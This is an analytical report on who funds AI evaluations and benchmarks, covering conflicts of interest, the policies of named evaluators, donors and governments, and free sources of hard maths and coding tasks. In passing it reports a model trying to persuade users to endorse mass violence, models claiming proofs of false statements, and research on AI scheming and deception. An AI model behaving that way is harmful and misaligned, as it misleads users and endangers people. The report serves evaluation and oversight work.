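SecureBio asks for less money than Apollo does. It asks companies to cover the cost of the assessment for some of its work with them, and takes nothing for the rest. SecureBio discloses in every public report whether a company funded it, and doesn't let developers have financial or organizational control over its research.

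SecureBio also has detailed rules on what companies can learn about its tests. It keeps holdout sets that it shares with no outside organization, and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on its other tasks. Its evaluations contain canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make it possible to search for leaked tasks.

SecureBio doesn't give companies the answers to the tasks it runs for them, and it reports only overall scores. A developer that learned only that its model had scored 60 out of 100 wouldn't know where the model needed to improve. If it also learned which 40 questions the model had failed, it could work on those topics and raise the score without making the model equally good at the rest of the subject.

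SecureBio's contracts forbid developers to train on any part of its evaluations. Outsiders could not confirm that FrontierMath had such a contract in January 2025, when OpenAI's promise not to train on it was only verbal. SecureBio has shown that an evaluator can take a developer's money without giving the developer the answers, at least for an assessment. A developer that pays for a whole new benchmark has more bargaining power and may ask for more.

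### Pay that depends on results

The AI Evaluator Forum tried to turn some of these practices into a common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Dave and colleagues note that these conditions cover access to models, contingent compensation (pay that depends on the result, such as a bonus for finding a model safe) and recusal (keeping people with a conflict of interest out of the evaluation).

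SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and METR contributed to it. They could agree on a standard despite their different policies because it allows both. To meet the standard's section on conflicts of interest, SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, but it still charges some companies for its costs. So the standard evidently doesn't require evaluators to work for free.

The ban on contingent pay has wide support. Apollo has the same rule, and OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on what an assessor finds. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please a client.

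Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 for a test that costs $150,000 to run, for a profit of $50,000. The fee doesn't depend on the result, but the client is 90% likely to hire the evaluator again after a good result and only 50% likely after a bad one. A bad result therefore lowers the evaluator's expected profit from the next contract by 40% of $50,000, or $20,000. This loss isn't written into any contract and doesn't break the rule against fees that depend on results.

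An evaluator that charges only enough to cover its costs has no profit to lose in this example, though it might have to find other work for its staff. This is a good argument for SecureBio's pricing over Apollo's. The argument for Apollo's is that an evaluator with some profit can build up savings and more easily survive losing a client.

Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Recusal works for an individual conflict, such as a researcher owning OpenAI shares, because a colleague can do the work. It doesn't work when the organization itself depends on a client. If OpenAI's fees help pay everyone's salary, Apollo can't replace all its employees for one project.

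Developers also influence what evaluators can reveal about their pay. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with assessors, and one extract classifies the agreement's terms and conditions as confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause couldn't publish its fee without OpenAI's consent. Clauses like this might be one reason evaluators that name their clients rarely publish their fees.

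### The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work in their offices. These arrangements show which conflicts of interest remain when a company gives evaluators access but doesn't pay them, although the work doesn't produce benchmarks.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the nonprofit research lab will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace.

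OpenAI still has a great deal of control. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says it will report which access requests OpenAI refused. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

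Transluce and OpenAI also plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even though it isn't being paid. Transluce's agreement removes only the payment, whereas the regulator in Gujarat stopped plants from both choosing and paying their auditors.

METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, which implies that neither company is paying for this work.

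According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo is probably being paid for this, since it normally charges the market price and OpenAI normally offers compensation. Assuming each person costs $25,000 per month, including overhead, the work would cost $600,000, which is a lot for a nonprofit or a small company to give away.

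Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and how they limited its findings. This improves on the confidentiality clause that OpenAI published a year earlier, at least if the right covers financial terms. The two organizations had already worked together, including on methods to prevent scheming, so Apollo will partly be assessing a developer whose safety research it has helped with.

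Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. It makes tools for examining models' inner workings, and its researchers will use its own platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

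The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an offer of that size would be thousands of times larger than a typical evaluation fee, and another could follow. Rules about fees don't address an evaluator's hope that its client will one day buy it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include provisions on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company recognizes that an evaluator's interests can extend beyond its current contract.

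### The policies compared

The table covers general policies, which particular contracts may modify. "Developers' access" means access to the evaluator's own tests.

| | Cash from developers | In-kind support | Developers' access | Disclosure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yes, at consultants' rates or higher | Has accepted computing credits | Equal terms for future benchmarks; OpenAI keeps exclusive access to part of FrontierMath | Names partners without prices; may omit work under $30,000 | Avoids subsidizing clients and helps fund public research |
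| METR | None, and no gifts from frontier company employees | Significant free tokens and model access | No developer has a funder's claim to its tests | Reports conflicts it can't remove; keeps some information confidential | Freedom to choose research, and accuracy |
| Apollo Research | Yes, normally at the market price | Receives model access and computing for its OpenAI pilot | Decides project by project what to share | Can explain the conditions of its OpenAI pilot | Evaluators deserve fair pay, and the industry needs to grow |
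| SecureBio | Sometimes, to cover costs | Model access for testing before release | No holdout tasks or answers; overall scores only | States in every public report whether it received funding | Covers the cost of assessments while protecting their integrity |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Yes, as donations | Accepts credits | No privileged view of hidden tasks | Names its lab donors and discloses credits | Pays for more games, software and outreach |

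## Who else can pay

Evaluators can refuse developers' money only if somebody else pays. In November 2023, before Epoch hired a lead mathematician for FrontierMath, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for hard benchmarks to test AI agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools such as a web browser. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million, about 22 times the highest outside estimate of the cost of the first 300 FrontierMath problems.

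People other than AI developers will pay for hard benchmarks, but developers might still be the only ones who will pay for them in some subjects or at some times.

### What the foundation's calls bought

Four of the grants total $9.7 million. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.9 million over two years for FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, to create biology benchmarks. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists three more awards from July 2024: $2.9 million for *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, $2.1 million for *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and $1.7 million for *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*.

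The awards came about eight months after the call opened. That is slow when models can saturate a benchmark within months, but some of the work was soon in use. By early 2025, British and American government institutes had used FutureHouse's LAB-Bench and Stanford's Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*.

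Philanthropic money didn't keep the benchmarks hard, however. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories. In its second call, in early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) therefore asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and probably take them days. In the first call, it had asked for a few tasks that would take a typical expert some hours. It also raised the maximum grant to $5 million and aimed to answer initial applications within two weeks, though a full decision would presumably take longer.

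Both calls were narrow. The first excluded benchmarks in which a model only answers questions in text, and Open Philanthropy gave MATH, an older set of mathematics problems, as an example. FrontierMath might have qualified on a technicality, because models can write and run code while working on it. But the foundation also strongly preferred tasks from real professions, and few people are paid to solve invented problems with a single numerical answer. The second call focused on abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as hacking and automating AI research, so a mathematics benchmark would have needed a specific argument linking it to a catastrophe.

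The foundation was also cautious because better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, a concern a developer wouldn't share. It decided that the benefits outweighed the risk, but it could decide differently about another benchmark, such as one that helped companies improve their models' reasoning while revealing little about danger.

### Why Epoch still looked for a sponsor

FrontierMath also fell between the two calls. Epoch hired its lead mathematician in September 2024, two months after the first call closed, and the second call opened after OpenAI had announced o3's score. But Open Philanthropy was Epoch's main donor and could have made a grant outside either call. Epoch hasn't said whether Open Philanthropy was among the funders it approached.

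Epoch had just received $4.1 million in general support, but an older budget helps explain why it still needed a sponsor. Before its 2023 grants, Epoch asked donors for $6.07 million to cover two years of research on where AI was heading. It planned to spend $3.42 million of this between October 2024 and September 2025, which turned out to be the year of FrontierMath. The first 300 problems would have taken 12% of that year's budget at the middle estimate of their cost ($403,000) and a third at the high estimate ($1.14 million).

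According to Epoch AI, the foundation gave it $6.9 million in April 2023 and the $4.1 million a year later, about $5 million more in total than its two-year request. Epoch may have used the difference to hire more people or to cover later years, but it probably still had some way to pay for 300 problems.

It is easier to argue that Epoch needed the money for its other research. A sponsor would let it build the benchmark without cutting that research, so Epoch's director had good reason to look for one even if Epoch could just about afford the benchmark itself. The search is therefore weak evidence that Epoch needed a sponsor.

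Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Epoch's donors, drew the same distinction. In January 2025, he directed $200,000 to Epoch to pilot a different benchmark, meant to help forecast progress toward human-level AI. In Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, he writes that Epoch has other funding "but not for this effort," and that benchmarking is especially expensive because of model fees and labelers. The grant would also pay for a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries.

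This way of giving suits pilot projects. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lets chosen individuals direct money and mostly defers to their judgment. Aschenbrenner only had to review a budget and write a few paragraphs. He kept the details confidential so that nobody would copy Epoch's idea. The sum would have covered the low estimate of the cost of FrontierMath's first 300 problems, but only half of the middle estimate.

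Donors have earmarked very little of Epoch's money for benchmarks. Epoch raised more than $10 million in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). Aschenbrenner's grant and the $70,000 for improving FrontierMath make up less than 3% of that. This share excludes Schmidt Sciences' support for a set of open problems, because Epoch hasn't published the amount. Epoch can also spend general support on benchmarks, but that money has to fund the rest of its work too.

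Epoch AI has much more money now. In October 2026, it received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, nearly half of the $47.8 million the foundation has given it since 2022. Another 300 problems would, at the high estimate, use 5% of the new grant. Even if Epoch needed OpenAI's money in 2024, it would be much harder to argue that a similar project needs it today, unless the problems had become many times more expensive.

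### METR's donors

METR, an AI evaluator, has raised large sums without developers' cash. Its first big grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists convened by the conference organization TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million in October 2024 for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, with about $17 million going to METR.

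Few benchmark builders could count on doing the same. The Audacious Project chooses one group of grantees a year, and Canary was one of ten in 2024, alongside projects on school meals, methane and the Great Barrier Reef. A builder that missed out might have to wait a year to try again, and by then models might have saturated the benchmark it planned.

The grant was also for more than building tests. METR planned to develop ways of assessing how well AI agents act on their own and to help companies and governments run the assessments. METR published its comparison of models with human programmers the following year.

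The $71 million that METR announced in August 2026 is in commitments, which donors often pay over several years, so METR may not have all of it soon. It plans to study what AI agents can do, test companies' monitoring systems, investigate incidents and run several other projects. Only some of this work would produce benchmarks, but even a tenth of the money would be $7.1 million, enough for six sets of 300 problems at the high cost estimate for FrontierMath.

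METR has also been the client for a benchmark. Epoch AI lists a 2025 engagement with METR to build a software engineering benchmark, and most of the engagements on that list are probably paid. So an evaluator funded mainly by donations can commission a benchmark from another evaluator, as OpenAI did.

### Governments pay more readily to run tests

Government bodies have tested AI models, but others produced many of the tests. The British and American institutes, for instance, used foundation-funded benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

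Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, pays for building AI benchmarks through a 2026 competition, *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*. It offers at least £4.5 million for projects with total costs of £500,000 to £750,000 each. A project at the upper limit would cost about $1 million, close to the high estimate for FrontierMath.

The grant usually covers only part of the cost. A small company can claim up to 70% of its commercial research costs and a large one up to 50%. At least two organizations must claim funding, and no partner can account for more than 70% of the project's costs. If small companies did all the work on a £750,000 project, they could get up to £525,000 and would have to find at least £225,000 themselves. If the average grant were £450,000, the competition would support ten benchmarks.

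The timetable is fairly quick for a government. Innovate UK briefed applicants in late April 2026, planned to announce the results two months later, and required projects to start by September and last 6 to 12 months. A benchmark could be ready 10 to 16 months after the briefing. That isn't obviously slower than a benchmark commissioned by a developer, since Epoch was still finalizing FrontierMath's holdout set four months after hiring its lead mathematician. But applicants can't rely on the money, because the agency warns that only about 10% may succeed.

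The other conditions would have excluded FrontierMath. Projects must concern health and life sciences or advanced materials. A British company or research and technology organization must lead them, though universities can join. The benchmark data must be open, so any developer could train on it. Builders must prepare a larger dataset and plan how to exploit it, for example by licensing it. AI developers are the obvious customers for such a dataset, so a builder could take public money and still want to please the companies whose models it tests.

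Other British schemes are broader or have a different purpose. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million program for new ways of checking that AI systems can be trusted, which could include benchmarks but doesn't have to. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, once asked outsiders to submit evaluations for extreme risks, and is one of METR's funders.

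In the European Union, charities have been paying for part of what a regulator needs. The EU AI Office, which gained the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models in August 2026, pays METR for technical help, though the contract supplies a small part of METR's income. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the charity gave the nonprofit FAR.AI $500,000 for evaluations of manipulation that the Office needed before it could enforce its standards. Founders Pledge also gave the research group Apart $200,000 for similar work over six months.

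FAR.AI had already shown that such a test could change a developer's behavior. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although the model refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Public money in the United States is harder to connect to new benchmarks. A June 2026 executive order directs the government to evaluate models' hacking abilities before release, which creates a need for tests but doesn't fund writing them. Founders Pledge argues that the American, British and European bodies all have to rely on outside experts for even their basic duties. It granted $63,000 to a coalition that built a common format for reporting evaluation results, and the US government's AI testing center has adopted that format.

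### Data vendors and investors

Companies that sell data to AI developers have started to support benchmarks too. Snorkel AI opened a $3 million benchmark program in February 2026. Snorkel AI (2026) says it has received hundreds of applications and accepts new ones on a rolling basis.

Snorkel describes its $3 million program as providing funding, but under Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions*, researchers get no cash, only the company's data services, staff time and credits for computing and other platforms. The stated size of a grant is Snorkel's own estimate of what these are worth. Researchers who need $100,000 to pay mathematicians can't use the grant for that unless Snorkel supplies the mathematicians.

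But expert labor may be what some projects lack. One benchmark in the program, Agents' Last Exam, covers professional work in 55 sub-industries. It had more than 1,500 tasks by July 2026, with a target of 5,000, and over 300 industry experts had helped write and check them. Snorkel AI also supported a revision that corrected 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of how well agents use a computer's command line.

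Researchers own what they build but must publish it under an open license, so Snorkel AI doesn't get the kind of exclusive access OpenAI has to FrontierMath. However, Snorkel can end a team's participation at any time.

Snorkel works with leading AI labs, which gives it a weaker form of a developer's conflict of interest. It has no model of its own to promote, and a benchmark that unfairly favored one customer would annoy the others. The conflict is more likely to affect which subjects it supports benchmarks in. Suppose a data vendor helps to build a benchmark of contract law and every model scores 15%. Developers then have a reason to buy training data on contracts, and the vendor already knows lawyers who could write it. The benchmark might treat OpenAI and Anthropic fairly and still make the vendor's data look more necessary than it is. Scores would also be harder to interpret if the same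 lawyers wrote both the benchmark and the training data.

Investors also pay for benchmarks. The venture capital firm a16z has given grants to SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and to ARC Prize. Like a vendor, an investor with shares in several AI companies may care more about whether the whole industry seems to be making progress than about which company wins. Investment firms that need accurate information have a better motive. Bridgewater and Sequoia are clients of Epoch AI, but Bridgewater paid for consultations and Sequoia for research on trends in AI training, so neither is evidence that investors will commission benchmarks.

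### Pooling the developers' money

Developers could also pay jointly. In 1865, after a boiler explosion at a German brewery, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI companies. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund, which would be $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion.

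An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An assessor that worked with only one company would have to stop working with it after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. They propose the fund for tests of particular models, but it could also pay for benchmarks if its rules allowed it. The smallest contribution in their range would cover eight sets of problems at FrontierMath's high estimate.

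The plan would change both who chooses the assessor and who pays, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did. But Gujarat could require its plants to take part, while nothing would stop an AI company from leaving a voluntary fund after a bad result.

The developers' existing pool, the AI Safety Fund, is much smaller, with a little over $10 million in total. In April 2024, the fund invited chosen researchers to work on evaluations and benchmarks, but only for models already in use (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). In December 2025, it announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Some of the projects were for benchmarks, including one by FutureHouse on AI-designed experiments. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, so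 applicants waited about a year, longer than for Open Philanthropy's first grants.

Apollo Research was among the 11, with a project to detect scheming by AI agents. Apollo refuses general grants from the companies it evaluates, so it must either see money from the pool as different from a gift made directly by a company or count the project as paid work.

Pooling companies' money weakens any one company's power over a benchmark builder. Suppose four companies each put $2.5 million into a fund that gives 20 builders $500,000 each. One builder publishes a result that embarrasses one of the companies, which withdraws. The fund shrinks to $7.5 million, and each builder loses $125,000. If the company had been the builder's only client, the builder would have lost the whole $500,000.

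But the protection fails if all four dislike the same result. A benchmark showing that every leading model helps people plan cyberattacks would embarrass them all, and they might prefer to fund something else. Pooling therefore protects comparisons between companies better than it protects criticism of the industry. Who runs the pool also matters. The companies' own Frontier Model Forum now manages the AI Safety Fund and will spend its remaining money on narrow projects.

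A government can run the pool instead. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has since raised £27 million from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The money pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, so it doesn't help benchmark builders directly. But developers were willing to put millions into a government-run fund, and OpenAI supplied only about a fifth of the total.

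### The sums against the price of a benchmark

The table shows how much money a benchmark builder could hope to get for one project. For comparison, the cost estimates for the first 300 FrontierMath problems range from $190,000 to $1.14 million.

| Funder | Amount for one project | Speed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, first call | $300,000–$3 million | July 2024 awards came eight months after the call opened | AI agents doing realistic work |
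| Open Philanthropy, second call | $200,000–$5 million | First reply in about two weeks | For benchmarks, abilities relevant to catastrophes |
| Aschenbrenner, through Manifund | $200,000 | One person's decision, with Manifund's approval | A pilot only |
| Innovate UK | Part of a £500,000–£750,000 budget | Two months from briefing to decision | Health or materials, with open data |
| Snorkel AI | Services and credits from a $3 million program | Rolling applications | No cash, and open release |
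| AI Safety Fund, second round | About $450,000 on average | About a year | Chosen topics in safety and security |

Each cash grant in the table could have covered the low estimate of FrontierMath's cost, and most could have covered the middle one. Open Philanthropy's larger grants could have covered the high estimate several times over. The builder's main difficulty would have been that none of these funders was looking for a test of pure mathematics, whereas OpenAI wanted one and could commission it.

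Developers' money may therefore be most needed for subjects that developers care about and donors don't. Even in mathematics, developers weren't the only source, since Nat Friedman paid for FrontierMath's pilot. But a pilot is much cheaper than a full benchmark, and Epoch AI then turned to OpenAI to fund the full one.

### Donors have interests too

Many philanthropists made their money in technology, and some of it is tied to the companies being tested. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same round. The Audacious Project's backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, whose wealth came respectively from Microsoft and Amazon, which both now develop AI models.

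These donors have less opportunity to affect a score than OpenAI had with FrontierMath. Donors who give general support don't receive the problems or the answers, and Tallinn has no model to tune. But Bak-Coleman's objection still applies, because a builder could be reluctant to publish something that would hurt a donor's investments. Ordinary disclosure may miss this conflict of interest. Manifund asks about a donor's relationships with the recipient, and Aschenbrenner declared none, but the question doesn't cover shares in the companies that a benchmark will rank.

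Dependence on one donor is a problem even without such investments. Coefficient Giving supplied $8.57 million of the roughly $10 million Epoch raised in 2025. Epoch could carry on without a client like xAI, but without Coefficient Giving it would have to shrink drastically or find a replacement very quickly.

Donors also influence what builders measure. Coefficient Giving worries about catastrophes, and in its second call it asked for tests on which a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. In the first call, Open Philanthropy wanted both benchmarks on which low scores would reassure worried experts and benchmarks on which high scores would worry skeptics, which partly answers any suspicion that such a funder wants alarming results.

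Funders and grantees often know each other. Ajeya Cotra, who led the first call, was married to Paul Christiano, who founded the research center where METR began. Open Philanthropy disclosed this when it cited METR's tasks as an example of the work it would consider. METR now lists Cotra on its technical staff. A foundation with no shares in any developer could still find it awkward to reject a former colleague's benchmark, or to fund one meant to show that the colleague's tests were wrong.

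## Hard tasks that experts need not be paid to write

Benchmark builders would need much less money from donors or developers if they could get hard tasks for free, and many such tasks already exist. Mathematics has thousands of unsolved problems, competitions produce new questions every year, and some existing programs would take a skilled engineer months to rebuild. But choosing the tasks and checking the answers still takes work, often by experts.

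### Unsolved problems

No developer can train on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but a correct solution can be hard to recognize. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a computer program can check. One pilot problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetry is described by the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians had looked for one without success, but a program can quickly test whether a given polynomial has this symmetry. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. For those, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search.

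Contributors guessed that the best-suited mathematician would need anything from a week to ten years of full-time work to have a 50% chance of solving one of the problems.

Epoch still pays mathematicians for this benchmark. They have to state an old problem precisely and write a verifier for it, but they don't have to invent a hard one. Three mathematicians on an editorial board then judge whether the problem matters. Even the lowest tier requires a problem that is at least 10 years old and that two independent teams have worked on, according to Epoch AI.

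This process doesn't catch every unsuitable problem. Epoch AI dropped four of the first 16 problems, two because their verifiers might not recognize a correct solution and two because the problems were not important enough. It later dropped a fifth problem because it was no longer confident that there was a solution small enough to check.

A philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, got the benchmark started by paying for the pilot of 14 problems in December 2025. Between then and the end of July 2026, OpenAI bought access to the verifiers and Epoch expanded the benchmark to 50 problems.

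OpenAI got much less for this money than it did for FrontierMath's first 300 problems. The questions were already public, and there were no answers to hand over. The verifiers let OpenAI check as many attempts as it likes without asking Epoch. Anyone else with a solution can email it to Epoch, which promises to do its best to check it promptly. If a model produced 5,000 candidate solutions to a problem and one was correct, OpenAI could find it overnight, while a university group would have to guess which candidates to send. OpenAI could also use a verifier's results as a training signal. It must report any success to Epoch but not the 4,999 failures, so the public could easily overestimate how reliable the model is.

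AI systems started solving the problems within months. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first in March 2026, as Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported, though this was one of the problems Epoch later dropped as unimportant. In August, researchers solved the M23 problem, which Epoch had rated a major advance. One of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. A day later, Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving another problem, on a grid of numbers called a Hadamard matrix, after three people working with Claude found a solution. By mid-September, people had in several cases solved a problem by actively directing AI, and Epoch created a separate "human + AI" label for these solutions.

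Researchers can't use Open Problems to compare models, which is one of the main purposes of a benchmark. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch retires the problem and gives no percentage scores. The number of problems solved is also hard to interpret, because Epoch thinks probably between 10% and 40% of them can't be solved in a form that a verifier would accept. If the true figure is 40%, a model could solve at most 30 of the 50.

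Benchmarks can draw on plenty more unsolved problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Checking was slower, as only 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which leaves more than 200 for mathematicians to read.

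OpenAI evidently didn't need Epoch AI's help to find hard problems. An outside list adds what Epoch calls a "denominator." Because Epoch fixes the problems in advance, readers can see how many the models fail to solve.

### New competition questions

Competition organizers write original questions and answer keys for their human contestants, so a benchmark builder can use them at no cost. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from mathematics competitions soon after each one took place. A model released before a competition can't have seen its questions. Software compares short answers with the official ones, and two human judges grade each proof.

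The 2025 version of MathArena had 162 problems from seven competitions. Running more than 50 models on them cost about $2,000 in fees, which is within the range that outsiders have estimated for creating a single FrontierMath problem. (The $2,000 leaves out development costs and the time of the researchers and judges.)

MathArena relied on public funding and computing from Google Cloud. Balunovic and colleagues criticized private benchmarks such as FrontierMath because their creators can give some organizations access and not others. The project's second paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), adds that the people who run evaluations should have no stake in the results. It acknowledges partial funding from Bulgaria's education ministry. MathArena ranks Google's models, so Google's support is a small exception to the project's independence from AI developers. But the questions and nearly all the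 models' answers are public, so anyone can check for favoritism.

Competition questions were once as hard for models as anything Epoch had commissioned. The best model available before the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025 scored just under 5% on it. A month later, Epoch measured o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, a benchmark it had commissioned. This is good evidence that hard problems don't have to be bought. But the olympiad has only six problems, far too few to distinguish similar models, and it happens once a year.

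It also didn't stay hard. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad and 97% on two competitions that ask only for final answers. MathArena's builders collected 12 questions from 2025 that every model they tested had failed, and the best score on those has since risen to 80%.

The team then used new research papers to create questions without paying mathematicians to invent them. For a set called ArXivMath, a language model reads a paper's abstract, writes a question with a definite answer and checks it in several ways, and a team member reviews the result. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of the 103 questions. A related set, BrokenArXiv, changes a true statement into a false one and asks for a proof. Models should refuse, but most claimed to have proved it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, the next-best model 38%, and many others less than 20%.

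FrontierMath was still harder than the free research questions. GPT-5.4 scored 67% on ArXivMath without tools, while GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version that could also run code, solved about half of the problems in FrontierMath's older tiers and 38% of Tier 4. So paying experts made the benchmark harder, though perhaps not by much for the money. But Epoch couldn't have used ArXivMath's method in 2024, because it depends on a language model that can write and screen research-level questions, and the models of that time probably weren't good enough.

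The method has other limits. ArXivMath's answers are in public papers, so models can't search the web during the test as a mathematician would. Its questions must also have short answers, which excludes most of what mathematicians do. Grading full proofs is getting cheaper, but scores depend heavily on the grader. On the 2026 olympiad, human reviewers and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6 47%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66%.

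### Results mathematicians haven't published yet

Mathematicians often prove a lemma, a smaller result that they need for a larger one, months before they publish it. The First Proof project uses these lemmas to test AI. The questions are realistic because they came up in research. The mathematicians already know the answers, but no model can have read them.

Universities have in effect already paid their mathematicians for the work that makes these problems hard. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how long contributors said their problems had taken. One pair had worked seriously for four or five months, and a team of three had needed four or five weeks. Epoch's advertised rate of up to $1,000 per FrontierMath problem would not have bought that much of a mathematician's time.

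The supply is small, though. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable questions a year. Each round uses ten questions, and the organizers can't reuse them because they publish the solutions afterwards.

The first round, in February 2026, had no funding. None of its authors worked or consulted for an AI company during the project, and they promised not to while contributing to it. They posted the questions for anyone to try. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that the organizers sometimes couldn't tell how much a person had helped.

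The organizers set up a nonprofit for the second round and asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and a grant from Google.org was pending in June. The money pays for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but does not pay the board of directors or the editors. The organizers also sought money from foundations so that they could test systems built by academics.

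Apollo's rule against donations from companies it evaluates would forbid this arrangement, but First Proof has strong protections against favoritism. The organizers run every test themselves and test only systems built on publicly available models. They label each system's solutions with an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so a referee can't easily favor a donor. Problem authors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. When they tried out their problems on existing models, they used only services that promised to retain no data. They didn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the OpenAI model in the later test, because it wasn't available on those terms.

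The next table adds the October results from First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil is an academic team's system that makes many calls to commercial models.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit for the human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
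| OpenAI's model | No official test | 5 solved, for $117 | 7 solved, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | No official test | 7 solved, for about $3,200 | 9 solved, for $1,888 |

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that both donors had their own systems in the October test. Longer proofs hadn't made the problems hard enough to stay useful for long. If the best systems solve another problem or two, First Proof will barely be able to tell them apart.

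Grading takes the most work in First Proof. In June, 30 referees met at Harvard for two days to grade solutions to ten problems. Epoch's Berkeley meeting took the same amount of expert time to find ten problems for Tier 4. A program can then check any number of models' answers to Epoch's problems, whereas First Proof needs referees in every round.

First Proof's first ten questions appeared without AI developers' money, so producing the questions didn't require it. Developers' money did help pay for checking whether the answers were right.

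### Programs and games

MirrorCode's builders can make its tasks harder by choosing a bigger program. Adamczewski wanted a kind of task whose difficulty he could increase almost without limit. Existing programs range from simple utilities with ten or a hundred lines of code to the Linux kernel with tens of millions, and programmers wrote them for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

Checking is automatic. The builders prepare hundreds or thousands of tests for each program, and Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the model's version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7's version of gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, which still counts as a failure.

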